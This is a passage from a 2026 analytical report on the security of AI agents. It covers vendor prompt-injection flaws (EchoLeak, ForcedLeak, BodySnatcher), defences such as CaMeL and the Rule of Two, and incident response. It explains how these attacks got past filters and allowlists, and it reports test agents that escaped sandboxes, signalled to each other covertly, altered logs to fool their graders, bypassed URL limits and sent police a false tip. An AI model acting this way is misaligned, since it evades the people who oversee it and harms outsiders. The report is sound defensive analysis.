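None of this would show whether agents are generally more dangerous than people with the same permissions. That would require comparing how often agents and people doing similar work make damaging mistakes, both per change and per day, and how serious those mistakes are. A company can make this comparison only if it can tell the agent's actions from the engineer's in its logs, which is difficult when both use the same identity.

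Neither company included such evidence in its public statements. AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage but had not published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon gave no figures to support its claim about how common mistakes are. The public knows Meta's incident report only through the press.

After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says these measures fit poorly with the claim that the cause was simply user error. But they fit Amazon's explanation quite well, since a second person might notice that a role has too many permissions.

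The remedy depends on reviewers staying attentive. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval of AI decisions a broken model, because "humans are not terribly consistent". The problem is worst when people have to approve the same kind of thing repeatedly. A colleague who occasionally reviews requests for access to a live system could still do this well, but one who has to approve hundreds of an agent's commands a day probably couldn't. Several reports said that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff, but Amazon denies introducing such a rule.

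The exposure at Meta and the outage at Amazon both ended, but neither company has shown that its incident was fully contained. Meta has not published how far the access went or what it changed, and Amazon has not shown that it corrected the role. Both companies confirm the basic events but have not published the records outsiders would need to check the causes.

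## Demonstrated attacks on Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow agents

In 2025, researchers found three flaws that let people misuse the office agents Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow sell to other companies. Outsiders know much more about these than about the accidents at Meta and Amazon, because the researchers published how the flaws worked. Nobody else is known to have exploited them.

A demonstration shows that an outsider could reach data or controls that should have been off limits in a particular version and configuration of a product, but not that anyone else ever did. It usually reveals little about how often an attack would succeed, because researchers tend to adjust an attempt until it works and then publish that one.

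*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration in which an email led OpenAI's Deep Research agent to send out private data from a connected Gmail account. The researchers reported 100% success in repeated tests, but the true rate could be lower. If they ran ten tests, for example, a true rate of 74% would still give them about a 5% chance of ten successes. And the reported rate would apply to their own test mailbox, not to a stranger's.

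Press reports and databases can easily present a demonstration as an incident. The line that opens SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says prompt injection "has been leveraged" to steal Salesforce data, but the first sentence of the article itself says it "could have been used" to do so. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) classifies a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN researchers as "direct harm to developers through potential unauthorized access". Potential harm hasn't happened yet, so counting such entries as incidents inflates the total.

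A demonstration still calls for a quick repair. An intruder used the Cline flaw while a researcher's report of it sat unanswered.

### EchoLeak: an outside email among internal files

To answer an employee's question, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. Anyone can email an employee, so a stranger can put text in the mailbox that Copilot searches.

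Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, found that such an email could make Copilot leak data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, which leads it to retrieve the stranger's email along with internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context, and writes an answer that makes the employee's browser send that information to an outside server.

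"Zero-click" means that the attack works without the employee opening the email or clicking on anything in the answer. The employee still has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. Ravia reports that the test email came up for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and messages, and the names of the user and the company. This data could be very sensitive, but it was limited to what the employee is allowed to read, because Copilot has no access beyond that.

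Copilot had no boundary between text from outside the company and data from inside it. Ravia argues that an email from a stranger should never be able to direct the model to internal documents. Aim Labs got past three Microsoft defenses: a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule limiting which addresses Copilot's web page could load content from. The rule failed because a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch content from other addresses on request, much as OpenAI's package server later did for its agents.

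Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began repairs in the spring, finished them in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers didn't need to install anything because Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, but the attack route stayed at least partly open for about four months after Microsoft learned of it. Ravia believes no customer setting could have closed it in the meantime.

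Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores estimate how easily the flaw could be exploited and how much damage that could do, not whether anyone has exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate in that the product was real and in daily use. But they report no evidence of attacks on customers, and their paper analyses published material without reproducing the attack.

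### ForcedLeak: a web form and an expired address

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce to build agents that work with their customer records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead web form saves a website visitor's enquiry as a record of a possible customer, or "lead". The security firm Noma found that a visitor could enter instructions for the agent in this form.

When Agentforce later processed the record, it followed the visitor's instructions along with the legitimate ones (The Hacker News, 2025). It looked up sensitive information about leads and sent it to an outside address. The exposed data could include customers' email addresses, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.

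As with Copilot, no boundary separated a stranger's text from the company's records. Salesforce did limit which outside addresses its pages could connect to, but a web domain on the approved list had expired. Whoever took over the domain could receive data without breaking Salesforce's rule.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. On 8 September, 42 days after the report, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. It also regained control of the expired domain. The flaw became public on 25 September.

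Salesforce described the repair and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area" in its statement to Hackread for *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. It did not claim that nobody had exploited the flaw.

### BodySnatcher: an email address as proof of identity

Companies use ServiceNow's platform for jobs such as ordering equipment and answering employees' IT questions. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from other programs such as Slack. When ServiceNow added AI agents to the platform, it also added connections that let outside agents give them tasks.

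Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found two mistakes in these connections. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it on any installation where the connections were active. The connections also accepted an email address as proof of a user's identity, with no password or second login step. An outsider who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could act as that administrator.

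AppOmni thinks these mistakes alone would have done little damage, because the impersonator could send messages to the chatbot or the support staff but couldn't see replies. The AI agents made the flaw much more serious. ServiceNow supplied customers with an example agent that could create records anywhere in the system, and Costello used it to create an administrator account for himself on a test target.

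The agent asked the user to confirm each step before taking it. This didn't stop the attack because ServiceNow treated the outsider as the user, so Costello could approve each step even without seeing the requests.

BodySnatcher worked because an ordinary identity check was missing. The agent received the attacker's instructions where it normally receives a user's request, as in the Amazon Q case, so the attack was not a prompt injection.

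An intruder with an administrator's account could have read or changed nearly everything a company kept on the platform. AppOmni's examples include social security numbers, health information and financial records. AppOmni also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells protection for ServiceNow's agents and offers no systematic comparison with other vulnerabilities.

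ServiceNow repaired the flaw on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, and emailed customers the same day. It was much more open than AWS, which withdrew the faulty Amazon Q version without announcing it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow updated the installations it hosted but provided updates to customers who ran their own or had unusual configurations, so the repair didn't reach everyone automatically.

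The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026, so those customers had 74 days to install the update before the flaw was widely known. They may have had some trouble telling whether they needed it, because AppOmni lists the affected versions of the AI agents application from 5.0.24, while MITRE lists them from 5.0.26.

### AI Now: asking an agent to inspect hostile code

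In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published a demonstration of an attack on AI agents doing security work. Programmers often use code written by strangers, and AI companies recommend their coding agents for checking it. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that running this check could give the code's author control of the programmer's machine.

Researchers copied a public software library and added a harmful program, along with text that led an agent to treat the program as part of the security check. When they asked the agent to test the library's security, it ran the program, which let them run their own commands on the machine.

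AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that the attack worked on four versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, with the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on version 0.142.4 of OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5. The agents ran on Linux without add-ons or special settings files. Both used a mode in which an AI system approves commands it classifies as safe and refers the rest to a person.

AI Now calls this an "out-of-the-box configuration". The Hacker News (2026) describes it a little more exactly as a standard installation with the autonomous mode switched on. A user who approved every command by hand would have had a chance to refuse the harmful one. AI Now doubts that this would help much, because it shares the worry of Amazon's top security engineer about repeated approvals and because some users wouldn't recognise the danger.

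The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they don't give the number of attempts or the success rate. They designed it for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes, so it probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one model. In some runs Sonnet 5 detected that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both models still ran the program.

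Claude Code did better against a simpler attack by someone else. In May 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, hid an instruction in the project for AI agents to delete code. AI Now reports that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents didn't. Protection against obvious instructions evidently doesn't extend to well-disguised ones.

The researchers stopped once they could run commands and did not try to break out of a sandbox, so they haven't shown that this attack would get past one. AI Now cites flaws that others have found in Claude Code's own sandbox, which are a fair reason not to rely on it alone. Still, an intruder gains very little by controlling a temporary machine with no credentials and no outbound access.

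AI Now says the attack falls outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies for reporting security flaws. It contacted both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce the attack, but it doesn't mention a reply or describe a fix.

The institute concludes that nobody can fix the problem in the model, because language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, and that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national-security work. The tests show only that several current models failed against one carefully built attack. The broader conclusions depend on the argument about how models work, which is strong when the model is the only barrier but weaker when the agent has little access to misuse.

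### Closing a route or removing a capability

Some of the vendors' repairs closed the particular route the researchers had used. Microsoft began removing certain kinds of links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it, Salesforce took back the expired domain, and ServiceNow replaced the shared secret. These repairs were necessary, but an attacker who finds a different kind of link, another expired domain or the new secret could repeat the attack.

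Other fixes limited what the agents could do. Salesforce's agents can now send output only to addresses that the customer's administrators have approved. This would also stop many attacks that Noma didn't try, since the attacker needs somewhere to receive the data. ServiceNow removed the example agent that could create records anywhere. Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's answers in some situations.

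Repairs of this second kind can create work for customers or block information they need. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned administrators that they had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. If Copilot ignores outside email, it will miss a supplier's message that contains the answer to an employee's question. Vendors probably prefer to close single attack routes when they can because of these drawbacks.

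Reddy and Gujral rate how well various defences would have worked against EchoLeak. According to their table, strict limits on outside addresses would have stopped the leak, but keeping outside email away from internal data would not. The text under the table refers to "our tests", but they ran no experiments, so the ratings are predictions. Elsewhere, though, they write that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer internal questions. That seems more convincing, because an email that never enters the model's context can't influence the answer.

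A capability can also return after a vendor removes it. AppOmni calls ServiceNow's measures "point-in-time fixes" and notes that customers can build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. It recommends a second login step for these connections, which would stop the impersonation even if the secret leaked again. Salesforce's list, too, protects customers only while somebody keeps it short and removes expired domains. It controls where an agent sends data but not whose instructions it follows, so a stranger might still get an agent to alter a record.

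AI Now goes further than any of the three vendors and advises against letting an agent read any untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary commands or reach critical systems. This would rule out most coding agents as people now use them.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" depends on

Published accounts of EchoLeak differ in how firmly they deny that anyone exploited it. Ravia writes that Aim Labs is "not aware of any customers being impacted", and later that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected". To justify the firmer statement, Microsoft would have had to search records covering all its Copilot customers for the whole time the flaw existed. Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral describe such a search.

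In its BodySnatcher advisory, quoted by Red Hot Cyber, ServiceNow said only that it was "not aware of any instances" of attacks on customers' installations. The official vulnerability record also includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". That rating reflects known evidence and doesn't mean that CISA examined customers' logs.

Finding no sign of an attack in the records is stronger evidence that none happened when the records would show most attacks. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that someone had exploited a flaw. If nine out of ten such attacks would show up in the records, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If only two out of ten would show up, finding nothing lowers it only to about 8%.

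Customers would have had difficulty finding evidence of some of these attacks themselves. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser contacted a Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker's server. A customer who searched its network logs for unfamiliar addresses would probably have seen only Microsoft's. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, the request left from OpenAI's servers, so the logs on the customer's computers might contain no trace of it. In both cases, the vendor had the best chance of finding evidence, provided it recorded what the agent read and where it sent data.

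ForcedLeak left more evidence with the customer, because Salesforce saved the visitor's instructions as a lead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* advised companies to search their leads for submissions with unusual instructions. A company that had deleted its old leads couldn't learn much this way. With BodySnatcher, the platform treated the intruder's actions as those of the impersonated employee, so investigators would have had to work out which actions the employee had taken.

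ServiceNow seems to keep records that can reveal an attack. In June 2026 it repaired a different flaw, which let people without an account get more access than intended. SecurityWeek's *ServiceNow Patches Vulnerability Exploited Against Some Customers* reports that the company found evidence of successful queries on some customers' data tables and notified those customers. ServiceNow may have run a similar search for BodySnatcher and found nothing. That would make its statement fairly strong, but the quoted wording doesn't establish that it ran such a search.

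ServiceNow attributed the June queries to security researchers or to customers' own research. The researchers told ServiceNow that they were only looking for flaws to report for a reward and had kept no data. But if a customer hadn't agreed to the research, someone had queried its live data without permission, which is more than a demonstration.

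## What it takes to contain an agent

Most of the measures that would have contained these agents are old. After the July attack, Hugging Face held a debrief for other companies' security chiefs. SANS, which trains security staff, reviewed the debrief and concluded that the defence had relied mainly on the standard playbook, carried out faster than most teams have ever practised it. SANS sells courses in that playbook, but the other cases support its conclusion, because in nearly all of them an ordinary control was missing or didn't cover the path the agent or intruder took.

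### One identity per agent, and keys that expire

Each agent needs an account that no person or other agent uses. Many sandboxes logged in to OpenAI's package server with one shared credential, so agents could write where other agents could read. With separate accounts, staff can see which agent did what and cut off one without stopping the rest. Most of the extra work is administrative, since somebody has to create, review and delete thousands of accounts.

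An agent's account should permit only what its task requires. AWS's build machine needed to read public code, but its token also allowed it to change that code. Companies often find the right permissions by logging which ones an agent uses for a few weeks and removing the rest. The agent will then sometimes fail at a rare but legitimate job that needs a removed permission, and a person will have to restore it.

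Credentials should also be short-lived. The agent requests one when it starts a job, and the credential stops working minutes or hours later. With this limit, Cline's stolen npm token would have expired long before anyone used it to publish version 2.3.0. But short lifetimes don't help if an intruder can keep requesting new credentials or choose how long they last. OpenAI says that on 9 July, agents got the rebuilt package server to issue them access tokens valid for a year. The service that issues credentials therefore has to enforce a maximum lifetime itself, and it needs stronger protection than the systems it serves.

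A company has to test each revocation, as Cline learned when it deleted the wrong token. Staff or a script should try the old credential and record that it was refused. If an intruder has the key that signs credentials, staff must replace that key first, or the intruder can keep making new credentials. SANS suggests asking when a company last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper". Companies put this off because it breaks forgotten programs that still use the old credentials. Rehearsing the replacement lets staff find those programs before a break-in.

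### No shared service, and no way out by default

A sandbox isn't isolated if it shares a writable service with another one. Cline's cache connected a bug-report assistant to the release pipeline, and OpenAI's package server connected thousands of test agents to each other. A reviewer can look for such connections by listing everything an agent can write to and who reads it. The list has to include anywhere the agent can leave a lasting trace, because OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through folder names.

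The safest fix is to give each environment a separate copy of the service. A cheaper one is a shared copy that agents can only read and that another process fills with approved packages. Either way, a developer whose package is missing has to wait for it. Very determined agents may still find a way to communicate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI had asked to test its defences signalled to each other through a processor's cache by timing how long data took to load. Only separate hardware reliably prevents this, and it is probably too expensive for all but the riskiest work.

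The network should block every outbound connection except those to approved destinations. Okta's address restriction blocked the Drift intruder's inbound connections in a similar way. The block has to be enforced outside the agent's own machine, because the agent may take over that machine. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network control for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one around the whole group of servers. It also bars workloads from changing their own network boundary. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials had created public gateways in OpenAI's cloud account, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

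Willison (2026) tested ChatGPT's sandbox in January and found that code running there couldn't make general requests to the internet but could install packages through OpenAI's internal proxies. This is convenient for users, but it makes the proxies part of the containment boundary, as the package server was in OpenAI's research environment.

An approved destination can also defeat the list by forwarding requests to unapproved ones. A Microsoft service did this in EchoLeak, and a public screenshot service did it for OpenAI's agents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had used free link shorteners to get around length limits on the addresses they could fetch. The limits were meant to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

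An agent with permission to read a website usually also has permission to send it data. In the same disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model didn't break into anything, and its instructions didn't forbid submitting forms. A proxy that let agents fetch pages but blocked submissions would probably have stopped the tip, but it would also stop agents from booking a table or filing a claim.

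### Why filtering is not enough

Many vendors use a filter, often a second model, to detect injected instructions before they reach the agent. Filters are inexpensive and stop crude attacks. But a filter that blocks every attack its designers tried may still miss one that an attacker has adapted to it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get past a model's rules). Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The human attackers, recruited through a competition with more than 500 participants, beat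 all 12.

These rates are higher than a company should expect from attacks emailed to its own agent. The researchers could try repeatedly and see the results, while a stranger who emails an agent often learns nothing from a failed attempt. The study is more useful for judging vendors' claims. Anthropic said in October that its new detection tools had blocked all the cases of misbehaviour it had found, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That was a test on known cases, and the 12 defences in the study had mostly passed tests of that kind.

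An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed, even against a model that resists injection well. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Newer models may do better, but AI Now's July 2026 attack still worked on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. It advised designers to limit the damage a misled model can do, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

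That same month, OpenAI wrote in a post about its Atlas browser that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to scams, which people also haven't eliminated. However, OpenAI emphasized training a model to find new attacks on its own browser, so that it could patch them before criminals discovered them.

A vendor should probably use both approaches. For an agent that holds valuable data, the NCSC's advice is the safer starting point, because a customer can check for itself that an agent has no access to the payroll, but not that a filter will stop future attacks.

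### Designs that assume the injection will work

EchoLeak needed text from a stranger, access to private data and a way to send that data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An agent that lacks any one of the three can't leak private data to a stranger in this way, even if an injection completely misleads it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can communicate externally or change something. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can search the company's contracts shouldn't be able to send messages on its own.

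Meta gave examples of how to apply the rule but did not measure how much useful work it would prevent. The rule must prevent a lot in some jobs, because a customer-service agent that looks up orders and answers emails has all three properties and so needs human approval or a narrower design.

The rule also depends on somebody recognising what is sensitive. A reviewer might have counted only two properties for Cline's bug-report assistant and passed it, because it reached the publishing tokens indirectly, through the shared cache.

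CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*). Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague the report mentioned in yesterday's meeting notes. One model receives only this request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the name of the report and the colleague's address, and send the report there. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the name and address. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against a security policy.

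An injected instruction in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the notes. The instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address. But the software would have a record that the address came from an untrusted document, and a suitable policy would block the email or require the user's approval.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, with its security guarantee. A system without the defence completed 84%. An earlier version of the CaMeL paper reported 67%, so better engineering may narrow the gap further.

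The guarantee covers only what the policies cover, and someone has to write those policies. It also doesn't prevent text from an untrusted source from making a summary false. A coding agent would probably lose more capability than an office assistant, because it often can't plan its next step until it has read the file it just opened.

### Five hundred hostile tickets

Suppose an agent answers a shop's support tickets, and over a month an attacker submits 500 tickets with injected instructions. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the attacker can expect about five successes.

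Assume also that a successful injection makes the agent use all its access for the attacker, and that nobody notices during the month.

| What the agent can do | Other customers' records the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Read all 2,000 records and reply freely | All of them, with 99.3% probability |
| Read only the record of the ticket's author | None |
| Read all 2,000 records but send nothing out | None |

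The second design works only if the shop knows who wrote the ticket. If the attacker can submit tickets in other customers' names, as BodySnatcher's impersonation would have allowed, five successful attacks could expose about five records. Sending replies only to the address already on file would prevent most of these leaks.

In the third design, the agent can't answer customers directly, because a reply could send data out. It can only draft a reply for an employee to check and send. The shop then has to pay someone to read every reply, and the protection fails if that person approves a draft that contains someone else's data. An injected agent could still change or delete records if it has permission to.

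Suppose the shop keeps the first design but buys a filter that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed. The chance of at least one success falls to about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), but all 2,000 records could still be exposed. A limit of 20 lookups per ticket would do more, because five successes would then expose at most 100 records. WorkOS had no limit of this kind on the application that a researcher's agent copied in bulk.

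The 99.3% figure assumes the tickets succeed or fail independently, so it is too high for some attackers. If the 500 tickets were identical, they would tend to fail together. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 show this effect. With a 4.7% chance of success each, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time, but the measured rate was 63%. The shop can't know how its attacker will work, but this hardly matters with the second design.

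### Alerts and records

Monitoring at both OpenAI and Hugging Face detected the agents before anybody stopped them. OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert. SANS says Hugging Face's alerts came in at too low a severity over a weekend, so nobody on call was paged.

An alert therefore has to reach a particular person who is awake and has the authority to stop the work without asking a manager. It also helps to decide in advance what happens if that person is unsure or doesn't answer. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly. Such a system will sometimes stop legitimate work. Monitoring also takes computing power. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new controls, which include more monitoring of models by other models, add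 an average of 20% to the computing needed for some aspects of training.

Decoy credentials are much easier to set up. Staff leave a false key where no legitimate program would use it, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Hugging Face said it should have had such decoys, according to SANS. Decoys should work particularly well against agents that try every key they find, though a more careful agent or intruder might leave them alone.

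To find out how far an agent got, a company needs records that the agent can't change. Software outside the sandbox should write them and immediately copy them to storage where the agent's account can't delete anything. In the Drift theft, the intruder deleted a record, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct what happened because other logs survived. OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own outputs and message logs to deceive the software that graded them. A transcript that the agent can edit is therefore poor evidence unless it matches a separate record of commands and network connections.

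Full records take up a lot of storage and often include passwords and private data, so they need protection too. But they let a company look for incidents it didn't know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic did this after its test agents reached the internet. But records alone don't contain an agent. Anthropic had the transcript of the false police tip from 18 July but didn't discover the tip until 28 September, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable".

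### Should models train without the internet?

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had replaced live internet access in the training of its most advanced models with what it calls an "offline world", a stored and indexed copy of web content in which agents can search, browse and use applications. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it had resumed this training on 1 October, confirming the date alleged by California's attorney general.

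OpenAI called this "the responsible approach" given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It says live access isn't necessary for training or "most evaluation", according to Engadget, and that it will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access. It hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

Anthropic reportedly disagrees. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, writes, without quoting Anthropic directly, that the company considers complex web research hard to reproduce faithfully offline and thinks isolating the training infrastructure would be difficult and costly.

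Anthropic's own announcement of 9 October shows less disagreement between the companies. Both have accepted an offline restriction for now, and they differ mainly on whether it should include training. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped using others. Infobae's *Anthropic desconectó a sus agentes de IA de internet* (2026) points out that the restriction doesn't necessarily affect Anthropic's products. Anthropic also said it would fix or remove training tasks that reward models for getting around restrictions, and it acknowledged that alignment training alone may not be enough.

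The objection about realism is fair. A stored page doesn't change after an agent clicks on it unless somebody has built that behaviour into the copy. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* acknowledges some limits of this kind in a related product, saying that cached search is a poor fit for work that needs current information, guaranteed access to a given page or evidence good enough for an audit. Infobae reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, has argued that isolated data centres can hold back research and the development of systems that need outside services to be useful.

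The other objection is the burden on researchers. A security engineer at OpenAI wrote on X in September that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, "in Iowa or elsewhere". He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI has not gone that far, and its researchers can still connect to the systems from outside.

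This makes the arrangement cheaper but less secure. On 20 September a model escaped from the offline world through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. The stored copy only gives agents something to browse, so the network boundary has to contain them. OpenAI had also kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its test agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

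OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws and tightened the restrictions. It reports that the test agents didn't find a way onto the internet that was both easy to use and possible to hide from its monitors. There could still be a route that is hard to use or that the monitors would notice. OpenAI's stated standard is stricter, requiring the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*.

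Working offline also doesn't prevent prompt injection. OpenAI warns that stored web pages can still contain malicious instructions, according to Search Engine Roundtable. An agent that follows these instructions offline shouldn't be able to harm outside systems, but it could still attack services inside the company.

OpenAI has the better case on training. When a training run with live web access goes wrong, much of the harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to take part, whereas the loss of realism from training offline falls on the company and its customers. The case is weaker for the final tests of a product that will browse the live web, because its makers need to know how it behaves there. They could run a few of these tests under close supervision, with form submissions blocked unless a person approves them. Neither company has published how much worse a model performs after training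 offline. They could estimate the difference by training two similar models, one with supervised live access and one without, and giving both the same live tasks.

### The first hours of an incident

Responders should first stop the suspected agents and cut their outbound access, without erasing the machines they run on. An agent that is still running can create new accounts while staff delete the old ones. Responders should then copy the logs, disks and, where possible, memory before rebuilding any systems, because a rebuild erases evidence that nobody has saved. SANS argues that rebuilding can sometimes be faster than investigating an automated attack, and Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its environment.

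The next step is to revoke every credential the agent could have read, starting with signing keys and administrator accounts, and to test that each one no longer works. Revoking only the credentials the agent is known to have used may miss most of them. Salesloft initially revoked the Drift tokens for Salesforce, where it had seen the thefts, but stolen email tokens kept working.

An AI vendor should warn other organizations as soon as it finds their credentials or signs of access to their systems, even if it can't yet explain what it found. Those organizations' logs may also hold the missing information. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and that request led it to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

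Staff should only then repair the route and decide whether to restart the agents. In early July, OpenAI fixed one flaw and let the agents back in before the people in charge knew what the agents had done. Before a restart, a named person must confirm that the extent of the breach is known and that somebody has tried the old route and could not get through.

OpenAI did better on 20 July. In the first hours, after it began stopping the evaluation, its responders shut down six computing jobs that agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. Later that day, they blocked the evaluation from running anywhere and cut off the sandboxes' outbound access and their access to the package server. But OpenAI took several more days to shut down all work with models in the research model's family.

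### Stopping all agents at once

That delay is a good reason to stop everything. In the first hours, responders rarely know which agents are involved. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others within a day, and any agent left running could have passed it on. If the agents are only taking tests, a needless stop wastes some computing time and delays the work by a few days. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research for any work that could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and later restored a more restricted way to run code.

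A full stop can do more harm when agents are in daily use. An agent stopped halfway through a job may have charged a customer's card without recording the order. Some agents are also part of the defence. Hugging Face used a language model to sort its alerts and AI agents to reconstruct the attack, so switching off every agent would have slowed its response. A full stop also doesn't block a thief who already has the credentials. Drift's intruder could have kept downloading customer records with the chat agent switched off.

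A sensible default is to stop every agent that shares a model, a credential or a writable service with the suspect one, and to let the others keep running but remove their permission to change anything or send data out. If staff can't tell within half an hour which agents to stop, they should stop them all, except any they need for the investigation and can isolate. This works only if the company has already prepared a list of what each agent uses and a way to stop agents by group. OpenAI is now building tools to halt work by type of agent, workload or task.

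Stopping too late is also expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting staff time, the two-week training pause or anything Hugging Face spent.

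## What it takes to explain an incident

Closing the route and revoking the credentials protects the company that was attacked. Other companies need dates, causes and evidence to judge whether they have the same weakness. The table compares the incidents on those points. A dash means the information is missing from the published accounts discussed so far, and intervals start from the earliest step with a known date.

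| Incident | Who detected it | First access to detection | Detection to disclosure | Extent established from records? | Checked by an outsider? | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Salesloft | About 5 months | Cloudflare told after 3 days | Largely, by Salesloft's account | By Mandiant, but only Salesloft's summary is public | How the intruder got the GitHub tokens |
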